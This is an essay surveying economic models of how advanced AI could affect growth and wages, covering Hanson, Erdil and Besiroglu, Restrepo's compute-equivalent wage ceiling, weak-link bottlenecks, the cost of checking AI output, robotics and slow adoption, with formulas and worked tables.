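In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes ordinary computers, which help people work, from machines intelligent enough to replace them. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while computer prices halve every two years. While machine intelligence is too expensive to use, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once it can compete with people, the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Wages eventually fall with the price of computers, unless people place a special value on human service. If work that only people can do keeps a 5% share of output, compared with labour's 25% before, the economy doubles every 27 months instead.

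Almost all of this acceleration comes from cheaper computers. Hanson's growth rate with machine intelligence is

$$g=\frac{a+0.27\,p}{0.23}$$

where $a$ is the growth of general technology and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. With $p$ at about 35% a year, $g$ is 45%. If computer prices stopped falling, $g$ would be 4.3%, no faster than his economy grew without machine intelligence. The reason is that Hanson, to be conservative, assumes that doubling every input gives less than double the output, so extra AI workers cannot sustain fast growth by themselves. He also mentions an extrapolation from economic history, with large uncertainties, that put the move to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025. That date has passed without it.

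Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that doubling all inputs doubles output, so an economy can grow fast even if computers never get cheaper. What matters is how much it saves and what an AI worker costs. Using figures for the American economy, they find that the growth rate would settle at about

$$g\approx 1262\,\frac{s}{c^{0.7}}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that goes to investment and $c$ is the cost in dollars of adding one AI worker. The formula ignores the wearing-out of chips and machines. They call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive". If an AI worker needs as much computing power as a brain, it costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a saving rate of 20% is just enough to reach 30%.

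The result is very sensitive to that cost. The doubling times below come from their formula with a saving rate of 20%.

| Cost of adding one AI worker | What the cost assumes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 15 worker-equivalents per H100 chip, at $60,000 for the chip and its electricity | 11 months |
| $15,000 | A brain's work takes $10^{15}$ operations a second | 2.3 years |
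| $115,000 | The same, plus an industrial robot at $100,000 | 9.6 years |
| $150,000 | A brain's work takes $10^{16}$ operations a second | 11.5 years |

The cheapest AI worker in the table can do only what GPT-5 could do at a keyboard. An AI worker that lifts, drives or welds also needs a robot body, which costs far more than the computing at the robot price that Erdil and Besiroglu quote. They expect robots to become cheaper as production grows but do not predict by how much. Growth also depends on how fast AI workers and other capital wear out. If they lost 30% of their value each year, the $15,000 worker would produce no lasting growth at a saving rate of 20%. Explosive growth would require a rate of about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

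### Objections and replies

Energy and land might still limit growth even if labour became as easy to expand as capital. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these limits are too far away to stop the acceleration from starting. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before reaching either limit. A hundredfold increase would take nearly 18 years at a growth rate of 30% a year.

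Land could also slow growth well before it ran out. In Trammell and Korinek's version, land earns 5% of income and the rest goes to inputs that investment can increase. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year produces 20% growth. The same progress produces 1.5% growth in an economy that still depends on human labour. Growth of 20% would be faster than any large economy has managed for long, but not explosive. The calculation assumes that other inputs can partly make up for scarce land. If they can't, output eventually stops growing however many AI workers there are.

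The chips themselves look affordable. If each chip does the work of 15 people and costs $30,000, enough chips to match the human workforce would cost about $7 trillion, or a quarter of a year's American output, before the cost of buildings and power. But Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation leaves out the rise in chip prices that heavy demand would cause. AI workers also need equipment. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital replaces human thought as the bottleneck once AI can do the thinking.

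Erdil and Besiroglu's reply about capital is less convincing. They note that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by about 15% at its fastest, so reaching 30% would only require doubling that record, with AI to help. They also calculate that delays of a few years between saving money and completing the factories it funds would reduce growth to about 60% of what it would be without delays, and conclude that this effect can be safely ignored. But if an economy would otherwise just reach 30% growth, a delay of a little over three years cuts its growth to about 18.5%.

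Someone also has to do the saving, and much of it now comes from wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that automation could weaken its own funding by reducing what workers earn and save. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which income from machines and AI pays for further automation without workers' savings. Erdil and Besiroglu take the funding for automation for granted by assuming a fixed saving rate.

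Government restrictions on AI might slow the process, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from adoption would be enormous and the restrictions would have to last for decades in most of the world. It is hard to keep a technology from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers defeated both bans. But a domestic rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis is much easier to enforce, and it could slow growth in the country that adopts it even if no other country follows.

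The boldest assumption is that an AI worker can replace a person in every task. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even partial replacement could raise output dramatically. If people still had to do 10% of tasks, and the tasks depended on one another about as strongly as capital and labour do now, unlimited AI labour on the other 90% could in principle raise output a hundredfold. They acknowledge that if AI only multiplied the work done on each automated task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

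In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI takes over only cognitive tasks and capital adjusts slowly. The working paper comes from the AI developer Anthropic's institute. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US economic growth reaches 15% a year, half of Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold. Korinek, Jones and colleagues don't estimate how likely this scenario is. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which the population argument depends on if AI is to replace workers of every kind.

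Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (a probability of 33% to 66%). Of the nine objections they considered, they gave five a 10% to 33% chance each of preventing it and the other four a 1% to 10% chance each. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine failed would be between 9% and 57%, which is lower at both ends than their own estimate. They explain the difference by arguing that the objections tend to fail together, because AI good enough to overcome one obstacle would probably help with the rest. That is plausible for shortages of energy or equipment, which engineers can work on, but less so for regulation, since more capable AI could also give governments more reason to restrict it.

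## The view that AI systems are capital

Copies of an AI model don't earn or spend salaries, as the duplicated biologists in Karnofsky's thought experiment would. The owner of the chips they run on keeps the income from their work and can move the chips to other work as soon as it pays better. Economists who regard AI as capital can fully accept the case for fast growth. They focus on prices, especially the wages people would earn once a firm could either hire a person or rent chips that do the same work.

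In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the developer Anthropic, concludes that people would still have work and wages. But compute would set the price of that work, and the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) would shrink towards zero.

### Restrepo's model

In the model, each kind of work can come from people, from compute or from both:

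$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of one kind of work, $L$ is the number of people doing it, $Q$ is the compute devoted to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to reproduce one person's work. If nobody knows how to automate the work, $\alpha$ is infinite. Restrepo's first premise is that $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). His second premise is that the stock of compute grows without limit. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and by his figures it has grown another thousandfold since.

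A finite $\alpha$ can still be very large, so AGI in this sense may be too expensive to use for many jobs. The definition also covers physical work, where $Q$ stands for a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines. Restrepo includes work that seems to need a human touch, because he argues that enough compute can make up for its absence. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never tires. Most of that needs only long hours and a good memory. He also describes the system as superhuman, which goes beyond human-level reasoning, but the rest of the model doesn't depend on that assumption.

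Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include food, energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level and a limited price while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Work belongs to the second category, supplementary work, only if the amount people will pay for more of it eventually stops rising. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the chapter on their economics podcast. Fradkin's comparison with satiation is closer to this definition than Benzell's description of supplementary work as work that has fairly close substitutes. Work can have close substitutes and still be a bottleneck. Suppose recordings are a good but imperfect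 substitute for concerts, and the number of concerts never changes. In the formula economists usually use for such cases, the price of a concert still rises without limit as people get richer, which makes concerts a bottleneck.

Restrepo's main result is that compute eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people kept one such task to themselves, everything else would expand while that task stood still, and its price would rise until it paid to move chips to it. From then on, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

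$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_s \mathrm{CEU}_s\,H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is now the total stock of compute, $A$ is the output from one unit of it, and $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\mathrm{CEU}_s$ is the compute-equivalent unit, the compute needed to reproduce the work of one person with that skill. For someone who can do several kinds of work, it refers to the kind that takes the most compute, because that is where the person saves the most. Supplementary work that people keep to themselves adds a further term, but always less than the value of the compute that would replace them.

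In the growth model with $K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$, labour and capital multiply each other, so more machines make each worker more valuable. This equation adds them instead, so an extra chip raises output by $A$ whether or not anyone works. The chapter's title refers to this result. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy they would not be missed.

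### The ceiling on wages

Once AI can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to rent chips that do the same work. The ceiling on the wage is therefore the compute-equivalent unit multiplied by the rental price of compute. By caseymilkweed's estimate, an hour of expert work takes half an H100-hour. If an H100 rents for $4 an hour, the ceiling on the expert's hourly wage is $2, and if it rents for $100, the ceiling is $50. Both rental prices are assumptions, chosen to show how much the ceiling depends on them.

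A chip could rent for $100 an hour only if chips were scarce. Owners rent first to whoever pays most, perhaps a drug company with a promising compound, and a firm that needs bookkeeping has to match that price or hire a bookkeeper. As the number of chips grows, the highest-paying customers get all they want and the next chip goes to someone who will pay less. The rental price falls, and so does the most a bookkeeper can earn. Restrepo proves that, with the algorithms held fixed, adding compute never raises the value of each unit. But that value doesn't fall to zero, because once compute can do all bottleneck work, twice as many chips can produce twice as much of everything, so each chip keeps earning the same.

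Better algorithms lower the ceiling on a bookkeeper's wage when they reduce the compute needed for bookkeeping more than for other work. If a new model needs half as much compute for bookkeeping and the same amount for everything else, the ceiling halves. If it needs half as much for every kind of work, each chip produces twice as much and its rental price, measured in goods, doubles, so the ceiling stays the same.

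The same sum limits the labour share, which can't exceed people's share of the economy's total compute when each person is counted at their compute-equivalent. The chips running at the end of 2025 could have supplied 180 to 240 million worker-equivalents, compared with 3.5 billion human workers. If those chips could have done every kind of work equally well, the labour share would have been at most about 95%. If the stock of chips then tripled every year for five years, the labour share would be at most 6% or 7%. These figures illustrate how fast the limit could fall, but they aren't forecasts, because the formula applies only after AI can do all bottleneck work.

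Benzell and Fradkin doubt that labor's share of income would reach zero. Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that it will fall very far within a century of AGI, from about 60% to between 5% and 20%, but a less than 10% chance that it will fall to near zero. One of his reasons is a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, who has to be human. Fradkin thinks people might come to accept a virtual priest.

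### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the scarcity of compute. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, because a chip that is doing one thing can't do another.

In Smith's example, a unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 of electrical engineering. Each AI appointment therefore produces $1,000 less than the compute could earn in engineering, so it makes sense to leave medicine to the human doctor. The AI has an absolute advantage in both fields, but its comparative advantage is in engineering.

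Restrepo's ceiling applies to this doctor too. If the AI does five times as much as she does, reproducing an hour of her work takes a fifth of a unit of compute. That compute could earn $400 in engineering, so nobody would use it to replace work worth $200. If chips become so plentiful that another unit of compute earns only $600 in engineering, a fifth of a unit costs $120, and the doctor can't charge more than that. She may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but at most 60% of her former pay. As *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle implies that some human work will remain valuable, but it doesn't determine wages or the number of jobs.

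Smith responds to the argument that chips will become plentiful by saying that a society with more AI is richer and will spend its wealth on still more AI, so the value of AI's best uses will rise without limit. This doesn't happen in Restrepo's basic model, where additional chips produce the goods that the additional income buys. But better technology raises both the value of a chip and wages. When Restrepo lets AI do research, technology and wages grow at $g/\beta$ and output at $g(1+1/\beta)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 20% a year and $\beta$ were 2, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 30%, so pay could rise quickly for generations while labour's share of income fell towards zero.

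Restrepo explains why AI would still practise medicine even if people had a comparative advantage in it. In the economist David Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises fully, but the other may not. When a very large country trades with a tiny one, the large country makes both goods, because the tiny one can't supply all that the large one needs. As compute grows, people are increasingly in the position of the tiny country. They concentrate on the work in which they save the most compute, and AI does that work as well.

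### Whether average wages rise

Restrepo also proves that average wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage there, and the rest of the economy would lose what they had added to it, which equals their post-AGI wage. If the old wage were higher, the move would raise total output. But an efficient economy already produces as much as it can, so the post-AGI wage must be at least as high as the old one.

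The proof requires that a small group can reproduce the old economy in miniature, that everyone earns what they add to output, and that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the settlers needed land and fuel, they would have to outbid the data centres for them, and Benzell objects that a powerful AI economy might already have used up the wood. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in this case. He replies that the total of wages and rents from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, but this would do little for workers who own no land.

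Even where the proof holds, it compares the AGI economy with one that has no computer automation, whereas today's economy already has a good deal. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one worker, and output is the square root of the product of routine and skilled work. Reproducing that worker takes 1 unit of compute for routine work and 4 for skilled work.

| Who does the work | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
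|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker does both kinds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI does only the routine work | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| AI can do both kinds | 100 | 26 | 1 | 4% |

The worker ends up with twice the wage of an economy without AI, which is consistent with Restrepo's proof, but only a fifth of the wage of the half-automated economy. The wage in the middle row is high because compute has accumulated while nobody knows how to automate skilled work. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition, in which wages can drop suddenly when someone finds the missing method. In a compute-binding transition, the methods exist but there are too few chips. The wage in the example would then rise smoothly from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew, and stay there.

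In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages collapse under full automation. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more of these tasks over time. While machines can do only some tasks, people concentrate on the rest and earn a premium. The premium disappears once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of capital and labour combined. With their starting values, machines can do 61% of tasks and the premium would disappear at 82%. This threshold rises if capital grows in the meantime, so wages depend on whether automation advances faster than investment raises the threshold.

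Their simulations cover four cases.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with an endless remainder | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

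In both of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. With their parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, which is also what workers would earn in the model if machines could do nothing. The wage ends far below its level in today's partly automated economy but no lower than it would be without automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's proof. In Restrepo's model, wages can end above the level without automation because AI is relatively better at some work than at other work. Korinek and Suh exclude that source of gain by assuming that a unit of capital replaces the same amount of labour in every automated task.

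In the scenario where some tasks always remain for humans, the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. With Korinek and Suh's values, long-run wages grow fastest when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and stagnate at a low level if the rate is above 18%. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government could avoid the wage collapse by slowing automation from about year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

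Korinek and Suh also consider automated research, and find that it can raise wages again after they collapse. In their model, output builds more capital, which does more research, and growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in a finite time. Restrepo gets steady growth instead because he takes the growth of compute as given. Neither result is evidence of how fast the supply of chips can grow. Korinek and Suh expect limited resources to stop the acceleration at some point.

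### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain than Restrepo that workers will gain. In *Discussion*, their comment on his chapter, they point out that the move from partial to full automation may leave workers worse off, and that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question whether people would go on earning what they add to output, since the owners of AI could become rich enough to dominate politics and change how the economy distributes income.

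Restrepo recognises that most income would go to the owners of compute, and suggests a universal income or public ownership of compute. Either would need a government able to enforce it. Capital ownership is already narrow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, cites an estimate by the head of the investment company BlackRock that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

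Another of the objections would favour workers. Thompson and colleagues argue that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. In Restrepo's terms, athletes' $\alpha$ stays infinite and their wages have no ceiling. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things such as health care, education and entertainment, a shift that a model with constant returns can't represent. Some people may also want to work for its own sake. Korinek and Suh calculate that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But they doubt that all such jobs would last, because it would be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges proved much fairer.

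Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in the years to 2003 to 4% in the years to 2018. Chips built for many parallel calculations, including those used for AI, have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency gains run out, more compute will require proportionally more money. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American AI capacity is tripling each year, and higher spending already accounts for about four-fifths of that growth. Slower growth in compute would delay the economy Restrepo describes and keep compute scarce, which would keep the ceiling on wages high.

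Scarce materials are a more serious problem for his conclusions about wages. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which AI can't make out of compute. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever if there is no fixed input. If a fixed input earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people no longer earn a premium over machines, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Growth eventually stops, and the wage settles at the return on capital, which is 0.14 with their parameters, or about a tenth of the starting wage in the main simulations.

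### Wages below subsistence

A wage ceiling set by compute might be too low to live on. Suppose a plot of land can either grow one person's food or hold solar panels for chips that do the work of a hundred people. If land is the only scarce input, AI can do one person's work for a hundredth of the plot's rent, and no worker can earn more than that. Food for one person costs the whole rent, so a day's pay buys at most a hundredth of a day's food. In general, wages fall below subsistence when doing a person's work with AI takes less of the scarce resource than keeping that person alive.

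Smith accepts this limit to his argument and illustrates it with horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they competed with motor vehicles for urban land and human care, and their owners found better uses for the land and care. Comparative advantage protects people when AI is short of something that people don't need, such as chips, but not when both need the same energy or land.

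How near this danger is depends on what limits the supply of chips. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that the main obstacles are specific to chipmaking. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for sunlight and land, the physical limits are also far away. But people can lose access to a resource long before the world runs out of it. Smith notes that farms take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that cash crops may have worsened a famine in nineteenth-century India.

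Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Such limits would protect wages but sacrifice some output, as slower automation does in Korinek and Suh's model.

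## The view that what AI cannot do limits its effect

Models of explosive growth and Restrepo's model of wages both assume that AI will eventually do every task the economy depends on. Some economists expect a few necessary tasks to remain slow or require people for decades, and argue that faster or more numerous AI workers will add little in the meantime. Their best evidence is the computer, which can invert a matrix almost instantly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

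### Weak links

Economists call a task of this kind a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, retells the standard example. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, rubber seals between parts, too brittle to hold, and better engines would not have saved it.

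Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the whole economy. They build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which bottlenecks can hold back growth despite rapid automation, though growth can still explode if AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas. In simplified form, output is

$$Y=\left(\sum_i \omega_i\,y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

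Here $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ compared with today, and $\omega_i$ is the task's share of today's spending. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily a cheap task can replace a scarce one. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a task that becomes 1% cheaper than the others is used only 0.5% more relative to them, so total spending on it falls. When $\sigma$ is below 1, an unlimited amount of some tasks produces only a limited amount of output.

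At $\sigma=0.5$ the formula reduces to $Y=1/\sum(\omega_i/y_i)$. Suppose 100 people do ten equally important kinds of task, with ten people on each, and AI then does nine of the ten in unlimited quantity. Nine terms of the sum fall to zero and the last stays at 0.1, so output rises tenfold. If the 90 displaced people all move to the remaining task, its output also rises tenfold, the last term falls to 0.01 and total output rises 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks therefore depends on all the displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks.

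The table shows what happens when the amount of AI work is large but not unlimited.

| AI work on the nine tasks, compared with before | Output if nobody moves | Output if half move | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 37 | 53 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 52 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 55 | 100 |

If no workers move to other work, going from 100 to 1,000 times as much AI work raises output by only 8%. The gain is the same whether the extra AI work comes from faster copies, longer hours or more chips.

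The first column of results is also an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers have used since the designer Gene Amdahl put forward the argument in 1967. If engineers make a fraction $p$ of a program run $k$ times faster, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

With $p=0.9$, adding processors can never speed up the work more than tenfold, because the other tenth takes as long as before. The economic formula matches Amdahl's exactly only when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Displaced workers can sometimes help with the tasks that remain, whereas idle processors can't help with a step that has to run in sequence. Much of the disagreement about weak links is about how often displaced workers can help.

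The evidence that $\sigma$ is below 1 is fairly good, though not conclusive. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, as the formula predicts for a task that gets cheap and has poor substitutes. They set $\sigma$ to 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace labour. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenarios, but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

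### Where the displaced workers go

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantity, output would rise by only 18%. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of output, or half of all pay. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If those people all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%.

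Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, estimates that people could do 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely. Barnett assumes that half of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the remote tasks then roughly doubles output. By the formula above, output would rise to 1.5 times its original level if nobody moved and to 2.3 times if everyone did.

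Barnett thinks an elasticity of 10 is more likely, in which case output would grow more than tenfold. Part of his evidence comes from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to working from home and output fell by only 9.2%. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the tasks that moved home were the ones best suited to remote work, and that government spending propped up output. The objection is strong, because the fact that accountants can do the same work at home is weak evidence that more accounting can make up for a shortage of bricklayers.

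The comment's other objection is that the elasticity can fall as automation proceeds. In the comment's model, an economy has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs some remote and some on-site work. At first, customers switch easily to the firm whose costs have fallen, and the overall elasticity is about 10. Once remote work is almost free, both firms are short of on-site work, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. An elasticity measured from small changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase in remote work.

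Moving between occupations is also slow. Korinek and colleagues note that a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. In their extreme scenario for 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher. This gap persists because many people can't retrain quickly, even with a strong reason to do so.

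Workers can move to tasks AI cannot do much more easily within a single job than between jobs. If AI takes over nine-tenths of a lawyer's work and leaves the negotiating, she can negotiate all day without retraining. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* examines when such a job becomes better and more productive, and when it employs fewer people. For the lawyer, that depends largely on whether clients want many more negotiations at the new price.

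Some tasks take just as long however many people work on them. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. For such tasks, the answer is closer to the tenfold column than the hundredfold one. AI with better judgement than any human scientist might need fewer trials because it picked better drugs, but AI that reasons only as well as people can't be relied on to do so.

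### Checking the work

A firm can make little use of an agent's output if it can't tell whether the output is right. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will become the main limit on growth. The cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, whose quality a person can judge in seconds.

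The bug-fixing example from the discussion of costs shows how tight this limit can be. Each AI attempt took 15 minutes to check, and half of them succeeded. A person who only checked attempts could review 32 in an eight-hour day and approve 16 good fixes. The same person could fix eight bugs by hand, at an hour each. So even if AI attempts were instant and free, output per person would only double.

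Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of people who can check AI output to get worse. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates entry-level work trains fewer of the experts it will need later. Competition also pushes firms to use unchecked output, because the firms keep the gains while others bear part of the risk.

One reply is that AI can do the checking as well. Computers can already run tests on a program or verify each step of a formal proof. For work without such tests, Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers create false confidence, since they are likely to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. This is a serious problem when both are copies of one model. But firms don't check everything that people do, either. They check a bookkeeper's work less after a few years of accurate accounts. A good record for one copy of an AI model would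 be evidence about every other copy, so trust could spread much faster than it does among employees. Damage from an unnoticed fault could also spread much faster. I expect the need for checking to limit AI longest where mistakes take years to show up, as in bridge design.

### Physical work

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Evolution improved human sight and movement over millions of years, but not the ability to play chess. A system that reasons like a good engineer may therefore be unable to rewire an old house.

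*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's account to include the difference in compute needed to reproduce physical and cognitive work. In its example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, and available compute grows by 22% a year. There is enough compute for all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but not for the physical work until year 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of national income.

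The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, the 92 years would shrink to about 17. Bara compares roughly the whole world's AI computing capacity with only 500,000 full-time workers, so neither date is a forecast. The more general result is that labour keeps a lasting share of income only if some essential physical task can never be automated or if compute stops growing. Otherwise, expensive physical work only delays Restrepo's conclusion.

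Bara's example also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which makes the two kinds of work better substitutes than they are in Jones and Tonetti. Output can therefore keep growing at about 10% a year during the long middle period, even though the amount of physical work is fixed. With an elasticity below 1, growth would fade, and the people doing the physical work would eventually receive nearly all income. Limits on what AI can do can therefore raise wages greatly even as they slow growth.

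Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also separate physical from intellectual work in their model because, they argue, AI expands at the speed of computer science, while physical capital and labour do not.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that the elasticity of substitution between tasks will stop mattering once robots can do the physical ones, which the blog expects around 2030. Energy might then limit growth, but human labour would not. The blog argues that robot software already learns well enough and mainly needs more data and compute, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Much of its evidence, though, is the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure work at a computer and are therefore a poor guide to when robots will be able to do physical work such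 as rewiring a house.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context and learn from mistakes. A new assistant editor may be worse than a language model on the first day, but after six months the assistant knows which writers miss deadlines, what the editor dislikes and which errors have caused trouble. The model may have notes on all this, but it hasn't practised the job in the same way.

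More copies don't make up for a lack of experience, because every copy starts with the same lack. Speed helps only a little if the lessons come from events that take months, such as a product launch. Catalini and colleagues agree that today's models have a picture of the world fixed at training, but expect this to change as models learn to look up current information and retain what they learn from their work. If that happens, the limit could become an advantage, since every copy could draw on an assistant editor's six months of experience. The models' scores on short tests are not a good way to predict when this will happen.

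### Slow adoption

Even AI that can do a job has no effect on the economy until people use it. Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a paper he wrote with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible.

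A higher test score is progress in invention, which does not by itself lead to adoption. A hospital that wants to use an AI diagnostician must still connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how its doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in fields where errors are dangerous, adoption will trail decades behind what the technology can do. Similarly, Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electrification took fifty years to transform factories and cities.

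*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. One difference is that an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory around it.

New firms may also avoid the slowest part of adopting AI, which is reorganising departments and retraining staff. A new insurer, for example, can have AI agents handle claims from its first day. Catalini and colleagues expect one person with AI to be able to operate on the scale of a traditional start-up. If they are right, AI could spread even if old firms did not adapt, because new ones could take their customers. This is most plausible in businesses such as software, where starting a firm costs little. It is less plausible for hospitals, because a new one needs the same licences as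 an old one and has to gain patients' trust.

### Helping people with what remains

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that developers put too much effort into making AI that imitates people. He says AI that replaces workers weakens their bargaining power, while AI that complements them lets them do new things and keeps their work valuable. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but no vaccines. The trap is that researchers, employers and governments all have reasons to prefer replacement, including taxes that fall more heavily on labour than on capital.

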